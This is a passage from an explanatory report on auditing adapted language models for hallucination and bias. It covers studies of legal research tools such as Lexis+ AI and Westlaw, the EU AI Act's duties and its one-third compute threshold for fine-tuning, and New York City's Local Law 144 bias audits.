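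To measure the actual drift, the auditor would need experts to label claims from both models blind, as with the lending assistant. The *DeepFact* results suggest giving the experts the checker's evidence to review instead of having them start from nothing. Contradicted and inconclusive claims need separate labels, since a false statement about a drug is more dangerous than a true one that a Google search didn't confirm. If the experts can't agree, as in arts and humanities, they need to settle what counts as a claim worth checking before a more precise score will help.

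### Whether the results apply to larger models

All seven pairs consist of open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and the largest pair builds on Llama 2, a 2023 model. Three families appear in two sizes, which gives some evidence of whether the harm shrinks as models grow. For citations, the loss was greater in the larger model of each family, for example 0.142 points for the 32-billion-parameter S1-Base and 0.110 for the smaller one. The loss of survey support was about the same at both sizes. The lower word probabilities disappeared in the larger models, so that finding is the least likely to apply to even larger models.

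Larger models usually start out more accurate. In all seven comparisons of a smaller and a larger model from the same family, the larger one had the higher citation score. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) cites an earlier finding that 55 per cent of GPT-3.5's references were invented, compared with 18 per cent of GPT-4's. But fine-tuning can make even a better base model less accurate, and these figures don't measure that loss.

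Results from medicine also suggest that there may be no general rule. *MedMeta* (2026) tested MedGemma and its general-purpose relative, Gemma, on writing the conclusions of medical reviews. When the models worked without source material, AI judges rated MedGemma's conclusions significantly higher. When both models received source material, neither the AI judges nor the experts found a significant difference. A hospital that plans to use retrieval may therefore gain little from a medically trained model, and can check by testing both models with its own documents.

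## Legal research tools: auditing the whole product for hallucination

If a product retrieves documents, testing its model alone can't measure how often the product hallucinates. Legal research is a good example because both models and products have been tested. In 2024, overlapping groups of researchers at Stanford and Yale tested general models on American case law, and then tested the commercial tools that lawyers use.

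### General models without documents

*Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh et al., 2024) tested four general models on randomly chosen cases from all three levels of the US federal courts. The questions ranged in difficulty from whether a case existed to what the court had decided or how the case related to an earlier one. The models had no documents to consult. GPT-4 hallucinated 58 per cent of the time and Llama 2 88 per cent. The models did better on newer and more prominent cases, and they often accepted false legal assumptions in a question.

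This model audit measured how much case law the models had memorised, which matters to anyone who asks a plain chatbot a legal question. A research tool can look the case up, so it could have a much lower error rate. It can also fail in ways that a closed-book test never triggers, such as retrieving the wrong case.

### How the researchers tested the products

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested three legal research products that use retrieval: Lexis+ AI, made by LexisNexis, and Ask Practical Law AI and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research, both made by Thomson Reuters. The two companies have long dominated American legal research. The researchers also put the same questions to GPT-4 without giving it any documents. They told it not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which may have reduced the number of "I don't know" answers and so made the products look somewhat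 better by comparison.

They registered the 202 questions in advance, so they couldn't later keep only those that the tools got wrong.

| Type of question | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General legal research | 80 | Questions from bar exam preparation, or about what a court decided |
| Specific to a place or time | 70 | Must employers in the Sixth Circuit accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult? |
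| Factual recall | 30 | Who wrote the majority opinion in a named case? |
| False premise | 22 | A request for a case showing that mere negligence by the government can violate due process |

Graders with legal expertise then classified every answer as accurate, incomplete or hallucinated. An accurate answer is correct and cites sources that support it. An incomplete answer either fails to address the question or is correct but cites nothing. A hallucinated answer contains a false statement or cites a source for a claim it doesn't support. A fourth grader regraded 48 answers without seeing the earlier grades and agreed on 85.4 per cent of them, with a kappa of 0.77. This agreement was far higher than that between the reviewers of scientific claims in SciFactCheck.

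In one hallucinated answer, Westlaw's tool stated that when a lender receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan, this counts as the return of part of the money. It cited *Robers v. United States*, a real Supreme Court case that held the opposite. A program that only checked whether the case exists would have passed this answer.

LexisNexis used a narrower definition in its advertising. After the study appeared, the company explained in *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* that it did not promise perfection, only that "all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool that linked to *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question would meet that standard.

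### Results

| Product | Accurate (%) | Incomplete (%) | Hallucinated (%) | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65 | 18 | 17 | 21 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42 | 25 | 33 | 44 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20 | 62 | About 17 | About 45 |

With 202 questions, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points on a rate of 17 per cent and 6 or 7 percentage points on a rate of 33 per cent.

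Ask Practical Law AI had about the same hallucination rate as Lexis+ AI only because it so often gave no complete answer. The last column excludes those cases and shows that its complete answers were about twice as likely as Lexis+ AI's to contain a hallucination. All three products hallucinated less than GPT-4 overall, but when either Thomson Reuters product gave a direct answer, the answer wasn't significantly more trustworthy than one from GPT-4.

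Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, and longer answers have more room for mistakes. If every word carried the same risk, lengthening Lexis+ AI's answers to 350 words would raise its hallucination rate from 21 per cent to about 31 per cent. Westlaw's rate was 44 per cent, so length probably explains less than half of the gap between the two products.

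### Failures that involve the whole product

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| The tool retrieves the wrong document | Asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, Lexis+ AI used a source on moral turpitude, an unrelated idea |
| The source is out of date | Lexis+ AI described a rule on searching drivers' cars as current law and cited the case that had overturned it |
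| The model misreads the source | Westlaw's tool reported a promise by the company behind the game Second Life as a ruling by the court |
| The tool gives no answer | Ask Practical Law AI left many questions unanswered because it searches practical articles by in-house lawyers instead of cases and statutes |
| The tool accepts a false premise | Ask Practical Law AI failed to correct a user who was wrong about Justice Ginsburg's position in the same-sex marriage case, which she had joined the majority in deciding |

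A model by itself can also decline to answer or accept a false premise. In a product, the documents it can search may cause either behaviour, and a good document can correct a user's mistake. Here, false premises contributed to at most 6 per cent of any product's hallucinations, although only 22 questions contained one.

A safeguard seems to have made some errors harder to detect. Westlaw's tool repeatedly stated a rule from a case that a higher court had overturned, without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool writes its text first, then adds citations and leaves out any case that Westlaw has flagged as bad law. If so, the filter leaves the error in place but removes the citation that would have let a lawyer discover it, and a test of the model alone would not reveal this.

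The researchers also compared each hallucinated answer with the list of documents the product had retrieved. They judged that poor retrieval contributed to 47 per cent of the hallucinations in Lexis+ AI and 20 per cent of those in Westlaw's tool. Reasoning errors contributed to 28 and 61 per cent, respectively. A hallucination could have more than one cause. These figures suggest that better search would help Lexis+ AI more, and that a better model would help Westlaw's tool more.

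They are informed guesses, though, because the products list the retrieved documents but not the passages that the model received. When Lexis+ AI answered a question about a bankruptcy deadline with a case about tax court deadlines, the passage may have lacked the important detail, or the model may have ignored it. Any fine-tuning by the vendor is another possible cause, which an outsider can't isolate without running the base model inside the same product.

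### Changing one part at a time

Researchers who build their own system can separate some of these causes. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) combined four general models with two search methods: BM25, which ranks documents by the words they share with the question, and E5, which compares embeddings. The eight systems answered 149 questions in English on the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and 168 in French on a national civil code. The table gives the share of answers with at least one claim that the evidence contradicted or didn't support.

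| Model | GDPR, BM25 (%) | GDPR, E5 (%) | Civil code, BM25 (%) | Civil code, E5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1 | 36.2 | 8.3 | 22.0 |
| GPT-4 | 30.9 | 20.1 | 15.5 | 9.5 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 20.1 | 21.5 | 41.1 | 13.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.5 | 48.3 | 45.8 | 32.1 |

GPT-5 did best with the BM25 search method, and GPT-4 with E5. A company that used E5 and replaced GPT-4 with the newer GPT-5 would have raised its hallucination rate from 20.1 to 36.2 per cent on the GDPR questions and more than doubled it on the civil code questions. No one could have predicted this by testing the two models without documents.

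Das and colleagues also report a stricter rate that counts only contradicted claims. For several systems, this rate is higher than the broader rate, which counts both contradicted and unsupported claims. That is impossible under their definitions, so the strict figures need an explanation before anyone relies on them. The broader rates match the published counts of faulty claims per answer, but they come from claim-by-claim scoring, which has the weaknesses already described for scientific models.

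The researchers then tried 142 more questions written by legal experts and found similar trends. False-premise questions in this set produced high hallucination rates, unlike in the 2024 test of commercial products. An auditor therefore can't assume that because one system handles a type of question well, another will too.

### The dispute over the Westlaw results

The first version of *Hallucination-Free?*, published in May 2024, tested Ask Practical Law AI but not Westlaw AI-Assisted Research. A Thomson Reuters spokesperson told Law360 (*Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate*) that Ask Practical Law AI was not intended for questions about primary law, and that the Westlaw product was the right tool for them. The complaint had some merit. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) added that the researchers had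 quoted a Thomson Reuters executive's claim that retrieval reduces hallucinations "to nearly zero" without acknowledging that the claim was about the untested Westlaw product.

But Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access to that product. It granted access after the criticism, and the researchers tested the Westlaw tool in late May. The tool answered accurately more often than Ask Practical Law AI (42 per cent compared with 20), but it also hallucinated almost twice as often.

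Mike Dahn, head of Westlaw product management, replied for Thomson Reuters that the company's own tests showed about 90 per cent accuracy. The company used hundreds of real research questions, had two lawyers grade each answer and asked a more senior lawyer to settle disagreements. Dahn suggested that the Stanford questions included types that customers rarely or never ask.

Thomson Reuters's 90 per cent accuracy figure isn't directly comparable with the researchers' 42 per cent, because the researchers also required a supporting citation. It is fairer to compare the 10 per cent of answers that Thomson Reuters considered inaccurate with the 33 per cent that the researchers considered hallucinated. Different questions could explain much of that gap. Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions and don't present their rate as an estimate for everyday use. They also found high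 hallucination rates on general research questions, but these included bar exam questions, which paying customers may also rarely ask. Outsiders can't verify Thomson Reuters's figure, because its reply gives no questions or grades to check.

### Newer tests

In *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026), a new Stanford team that included Daniel Ho, a co-author of both 2024 studies, tested the companies' tools for comparing laws across states. The team asked the tools 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance, such as whether a state lets unemployed people keep their benefits while starting a business. The answer key came from a survey that government lawyers spend more than six months compiling.

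Lexis+ AI was right 64 per cent of the time and Westlaw's tool 58 per cent, but they made different kinds of errors. Westlaw's tool wrongly reported a law 596 times, while Lexis+ AI found only 29 per cent of the laws in the answer key. Lexis+ AI scored 65 per cent in 2024, but the similar scores don't show that the product stayed the same, because the newer test covered a different feature and a guess on a yes-or-no question is often right.

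A research tool called STARA did best, with 83 per cent. Ho had helped build it, so the team had an interest in the result. The researchers checked STARA's apparent errors by hand and found that in 135 of 181 cases it had correctly identified a law that the government lawyers had missed. Correcting the answer key raised its accuracy to 92 per cent. Afane and colleagues didn't check every answer from the commercial tools in this way, so the fair comparison is between those tools' scores and STARA's original 83 per cent.

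The settings mattered as well. Westlaw's tool accepted only 300 characters per question, so the researchers had to cut most of the context that the other tools received. Lexis+ AI could search all states at once or three at a time. On 24 questions that the researchers tried both ways, accuracy was 66 per cent with all states and 83 per cent with three. That is a difference of only four questions, but 12 answers changed between modes, so an audit has to record which mode it used.

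Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, took a broader approach. For its *VLAIR* report (2025), it put 200 American legal research questions to three legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), ChatGPT and a group of lawyers. According to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025), the four AI products scored within four points of each other, which is too close to rank them confidently on 200 questions. Alexi reported in a press release that its accuracy was 80 per cent, compared with 71 per cent for the lawyers. A tool's error rate is hard to interpret without a comparison like this.

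The market leaders are missing from the published results. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then didn't want its results made public. If vendors can withdraw after seeing their scores, the published scores will tend to be better than those of the market as a whole.

The worst result came from *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026), in which experienced public defenders put 100 of their own questions to NotebookLM, a general application that answers from documents its users supply. Although it had a small set of relevant briefs, 66 per cent of its answers had problems. These included failures to deal with legal nuance as well as invented citations, so the figure measures faults that would matter to a defender, not hallucination alone.

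### The missing test of a legal model

None of these tests shows how legal fine-tuning affects hallucination. *SaulLM-7B* (2024) describes an open model trained on legal text and evaluates it on legal tasks and on how well it predicts legal documents. No published study appears to compare the hallucination rate of SaulLM, or of a similar legal model, with that of its base model.

Such a study wouldn't need a vendor's cooperation, because anyone can download SaulLM. Researchers could ask both models the questions from *Large Legal Fictions* without documents, then give both the same retrieved passages and ask them research questions. If the legal model did better only without documents, fine-tuning would be of little use in a product that already has good retrieval. If it did worse only with documents, it might have learned to rely on memorized information instead of the passages supplied.

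### What a repeatable audit needs

An auditor needs a product that stays the same during the test. Lexis+ AI's answers changed while Magesh and colleagues were testing it, and LexisNexis released a new version soon after they finished. The vendor should freeze one version, or at least record which model, prompt, search index and filters produced each answer, along with the settings the user chose.

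The test questions should include a random sample of what users really ask, which only the vendor can supply. A separate set of hard questions, such as those on overturned cases or false premises, is useful for finding faults, but the auditor should report the hallucination rate for each set separately. Separate rates would have settled much of the argument between the Stanford researchers and Thomson Reuters. Real questions also contain clients' secrets. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* warns that case details sent to a commercial model may lose the protection of attorney–client privilege, so an auditor would need consent or careful editing before reusing them.

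Lawyers then have to read the cited sources. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a claim is reliable only if its source supports it for the relevant jurisdiction, date, court and stage of the case. Thomson Reuters's procedure of two graders and a senior lawyer is a sensible way to apply this standard, as long as the graders don't know which product or version wrote the answer. The graders also need to be able to correct the answer key, given how many laws the government lawyers missed.

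To find the cause of an error, the auditor needs logs of the passages the model received and its output before filtering. The auditor can then insert the right passage by hand and ask again. If the answer becomes correct, retrieval was probably at fault. If it stays wrong, the vendor can run the base model with the same passages and prompt to see whether fine-tuning made the difference. Outside researchers rarely get such logs. LexisNexis's terms also forbid automated access, so researchers had to paste in questions one at a time even for the basic test.

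The vendor and the auditor should agree in advance which changes require a new test. These should include a new model, prompt, search index or filter, since the results for GPT-4 and GPT-5 show that an apparent upgrade can increase hallucination. A small test will miss moderate changes. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the hallucination rate from 17 to 22 per cent, an auditor would need about 1,000 questions for each version, although asking both versions the same questions usually reduces the number.

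Each audit needs some new questions. In the journal version of their study, Magesh and colleagues (2025) say that they are keeping half of their questions private so that future models can't memorise the answers. But they had already typed all 202 questions into the companies' products, because there is no other way to test those products.

Changes in the law can also make an answer key out of date. In 2024, the researchers marked an Ask Practical Law AI answer as false because it said that people under domestic-violence restraining orders could be barred from buying a gun in the Fifth Circuit, where the court had struck down the federal law on possession. The Supreme Court upheld that law in June 2024, so a grader using the old key would now mark an up-to-date answer as false. Old results also remain in use. In April 2026, LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* still cited the 2024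 study to warn lawyers about the two companies' products.

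## Who must audit an adapted model: European and New York City rules

The audits described so far were voluntary, so Thomson Reuters could refuse three requests to test its Westlaw tool before it agreed. Two laws make some testing compulsory. The European Union's AI Act places most of the duty on whoever builds an application for a sensitive use, such as lending or emergency triage. New York City's Local Law 144 places the duty on employers that use software to help choose whom to hire or promote.

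### What model developers owe under the AI Act

The Act's main duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops a model or an AI system and brings it to market or into use under its own name. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider of a general-purpose model must keep records of how it trained and tested the model, tell companies that build on the model about its capabilities and limits, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission enforces these rules and gained the power to impose fines in August 2026.

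Most of these duties concern disclosure. Providers must record the results of their evaluations, but the Act doesn't prescribe a bias or hallucination test for every model. Only providers of the most powerful models must evaluate and reduce "systemic risks", such as large-scale harm to public health or fundamental rights. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers of free, open-source models below that level don't have to give documentation to companies that build on those models, so a hospital that downloads one may get less information than a hospital that pays for a closed model.

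### The one-third threshold

The Act recognises that fine-tuning can produce a new model, but it doesn't specify when the organisation that did the fine-tuning becomes the new model's provider. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025), an organisation becomes the provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion for such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

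For a typical language model, the guidelines estimate computation as follows:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Qwen2.5-7B, the base model in the triage audit, has about 7.6 billion parameters, and its developer trained it on about 18 trillion tokens. Suppose a European hospital fine-tunes it in one pass over 117,000 visits of 500 tokens each.

| | Calculation | Operations |
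|---|---|---|
| Original training | 6 × 7.6 billion × 18 trillion | 8.2 × 10²³ |
| Threshold | One third of the original training | 2.7 × 10²³ |
| Fine-tuning | 6 × 7.6 billion × 58.5 million | 2.7 × 10¹⁸ |

The fine-tuning uses about 1/100,000 of the computation needed to reach the threshold. To reach it, the hospital would have to train on 6 trillion tokens, or 12 billion emergency visits. LoRA would use even less computation. If the hospital couldn't find out or estimate the original training computation, it would use a fallback threshold of a third of 10²³ operations, and the fine-tuning would use about 1/12,000 of that.

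The Commission accepts that few modifications currently meet the criterion and says it is mainly forward-looking. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the Act differently.

Computation is a reasonable guide to how much new material a model could have learned, but a poor guide to drift. In the experiment by Pletenev and colleagues, a model lost hundreds of correct answers after training on just ten new facts, and the lending assistant drifted after training on about a thousand loan decisions. Even an organisation that crossed the threshold would mainly have to document its changes and the data it had used. It would have to repeat a bias test only if the original model was in the systemic-risk class, and then only as far as the bias posed a systemic risk.

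### Duties that depend on the use

An organisation far below the threshold can still be the provider of an AI system, which in practice means an application. *General-purpose AI models*, by the law firm CMS, gives the example of a company that lightly fine-tunes a model and offers it to customers as a chatbot under its own brand. The company is the provider of that system. If the system's intended use is high-risk, the company has much heavier duties, whether it fine-tuned the model or only wrote a prompt for it.

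Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, which include assessing people's creditworthiness and emergency patient triage. Recruitment is also on the list, and some AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, counts as high-risk too. Among other things, the provider of a high-risk system must:

- examine the training and test data for biases that could harm people's health, violate their fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to correct them;
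- achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and state it in the instructions for use;
- monitor the system's performance after launch.

For most uses in Annex III, including lending, the provider assesses its own compliance. A European hospital that built a triage tool for its own emergency department would be both provider and user. It might need an outside assessor, but only because the tool was also a medical device.

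These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. A system launched before the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, although providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private bank that launches a lending assistant in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design might therefore never have to meet the requirements.

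It is unclear how often fine-tuning will trigger a new assessment. Under Article 25 of the Act, a company that substantially modifies another company's high-risk system becomes its provider. But the Act does not count changes that the provider planned for in its first assessment as substantial modifications. A bank that included yearly retraining in that assessment might not need a new formal assessment each year, though it would still have to monitor accuracy. The Commission's AI Office was still developing guidelines on this in June 2026, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE.

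The July 2026 regulation also requires the original provider of a modified system to share technical documentation, disclose known failure modes and give the access needed for testing when another company takes over as provider. The original provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A company that supplies a model for a high-risk system must agree in writing what information and access it will provide, even if the model is a free general-purpose one. It is hard to see how that will work for a model that thousands of organisations download without contacting the developer.

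One change that already applies lets organisations process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when they strictly need it to find and correct bias. The European Union extended this permission to providers and users of systems that aren't high-risk, but added that it "does not create any obligation to conduct such bias detection and correction". The organisation must also prevent other parties from accessing the data, which, read literally, could exclude an outside auditor. A counterfactual test doesn't need this data because the auditor invents the patient's background. But testing whether a triage tool underrates sickle-cell pain may require real patients' ethnicity and outcomes.

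### New York City's yearly audit

Local Law 144 has been in force since July 2023 and covers automated employment decision tools, software that scores, classifies or recommends candidates for a job or promotion. IAPP's *Practical considerations for bias audits under NYC Local Law 144* explains that an employer or employment agency must have had such a tool audited for bias within the year before using it. The auditor must be independent, and the employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

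The audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

Suppose a tool selects 60 of 200 women (30 per cent) and 90 of 200 men (45 per cent). The impact ratio for women is 30 ÷ 45, or 0.67, so the tool selected women at two thirds of the rate for men. If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median. The city's rules require ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.

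The four-fifths rule, a long-standing federal guideline, treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.67 and keep using the tool, although ordinary discrimination law still applies.

The ratio is useful because it measures outcomes for applicants, whatever the cause. But the men and women in the example may have had different qualifications, so the gap doesn't prove bias, and a ratio of 1 wouldn't rule it out. A counterfactual test would be better evidence. The ratio is also less reliable when groups are small. If the tool had selected 6 of 20 women and 9 of 20 men, the ratio would still be 0.67, but the difference could easily be due to chance. With 200 people in each group and the same selection rates, chance would produce a gap that large less than 1 per cent of the time.

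### What studies of compliance found

*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (5 per cent) and notices to candidates from 13. Some of the other employers may not have used a tool that the law covers, so the missing documents don't prove that they broke it. New York City's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Employers judge this themselves, and one that gives a tool's score no more weight than an interview can lawfully publish nothing. Outsiders usually can't tell whether an employer that publishes nothing is exempt or breaking the law.

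In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) analysed all 116 public audits they could find up to early November 2024 and described extensive difficulties in finding them. In *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners and concluded that New York City's law had not effectively established an auditing regime, partly because it left key terms unclear.

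In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 between July 2023 and June 2025. The review called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance checks, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, while the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one. The department had particular trouble when employers didn't disclose that they used AI, according to the Comptroller's announcement, reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Few applicants will report these employers, because they don't know the tool is being used.

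These figures concern compliance with the law, and don't establish how many of the tools were biased.

### Gaps in both laws

| | EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Local Law 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | Mainly the provider of the system | Employer or employment agency |
| Who does the assessment | Usually the provider itself | An independent auditor |
| Uses covered | Listed uses and some regulated products | Hiring and promotion in New York City |
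| Bias | Provider examines the data and chooses the tests | Impact ratios by sex and race or ethnicity |
| Hallucination | No specific test, only a general accuracy duty | Not covered |
| After new fine-tuning | New assessment only after a substantial modification | No new audit until the yearly one |
| Start | December 2027 or August 2028 | July 2023 |

The EU's accuracy requirement could cover hallucination, but the provider has some freedom to choose what to measure. For example, the provider of a triage tool might report how often the tool agreed with nurses without counting false statements in the tool's written explanations.

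Many of the applications discussed earlier fall outside both laws. Annex III covers legal research tools intended for courts, but not those intended for law firms, so the products that Magesh and colleagues tested would have no high-risk duties in ordinary use. A tool that only drafts hospital notes is also outside the list, unless it qualifies as a medical device. But according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), draft guidelines from May 2026 treat a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and doesn't exclude high-risk uses.

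Under New York City's law, an employer could fine-tune its hiring tool the day after an audit and keep using the old results until the audit is a year old. It could also change the prompt without a new audit, even though Karvonen and Marks found that models that had seemed fair showed bias once the prompt included details about the employer. The law also doesn't require audits to check for bias by age or disability.

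### Whether the adapting company should have the duty

The company that adapts a model has the adapted weights and the fine-tuning data, while the original developer often has neither. The adapting company also chooses the training data and settings that cause drift, and having to pay for the audit would give it a reason to choose them carefully. The European Commission similarly argues that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how modifications above the Commission's threshold will change systemic risk. The experiments on bias and refusals suggest that developers can't reliably foresee the effects of much smaller modifications either.

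The cost of auditing is a serious objection for small firms. Suppose a lender needs experts to read 300 answers, as in the earlier estimate for detecting citations of protected traits. If two experts each spend five minutes on every answer, testing one version of the model once takes 50 hours of work. The EU lets small and medium-sized companies use a simpler documentation form, scales their quality-management duties to their size and caps their fines at a lower level. These measures reduce paperwork and penalties, but not the number of answers experts have to read.

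The adapting company may also know little about the base model's training data. The Commission notes that an open-source release doesn't necessarily reveal much about that data. It would therefore be unfair to expect the company to explain or correct every bias its model inherits. But the company can still test for bias by comparing the base and adapted models' answers, which doesn't require the training data. If it finds a serious fault it can't correct, it can choose another model.

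Companies that adapt the same model could build on the developer's tests if the developer published its questions, scoring method and results. Each company could then rerun the relevant tests and add cases from its own work. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) suggests using contracts to divide responsibility between the developer and the company that modifies the model. Such contracts are more realistic for a large bank buying a closed model than for a clinic downloading a free one.

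The New York City law makes the employer responsible for the audit, even if a vendor fine-tuned the tool. The employer knows whom it hired but usually can't inspect the model. An employer that has never used the tool can rely on an audit based on other employers' applicants, so the published ratio may be a poor guide to how the tool treats its own applicants. It would make more sense for the vendor to test the model after each fine-tuning and for each employer to check the results among its own applicants.
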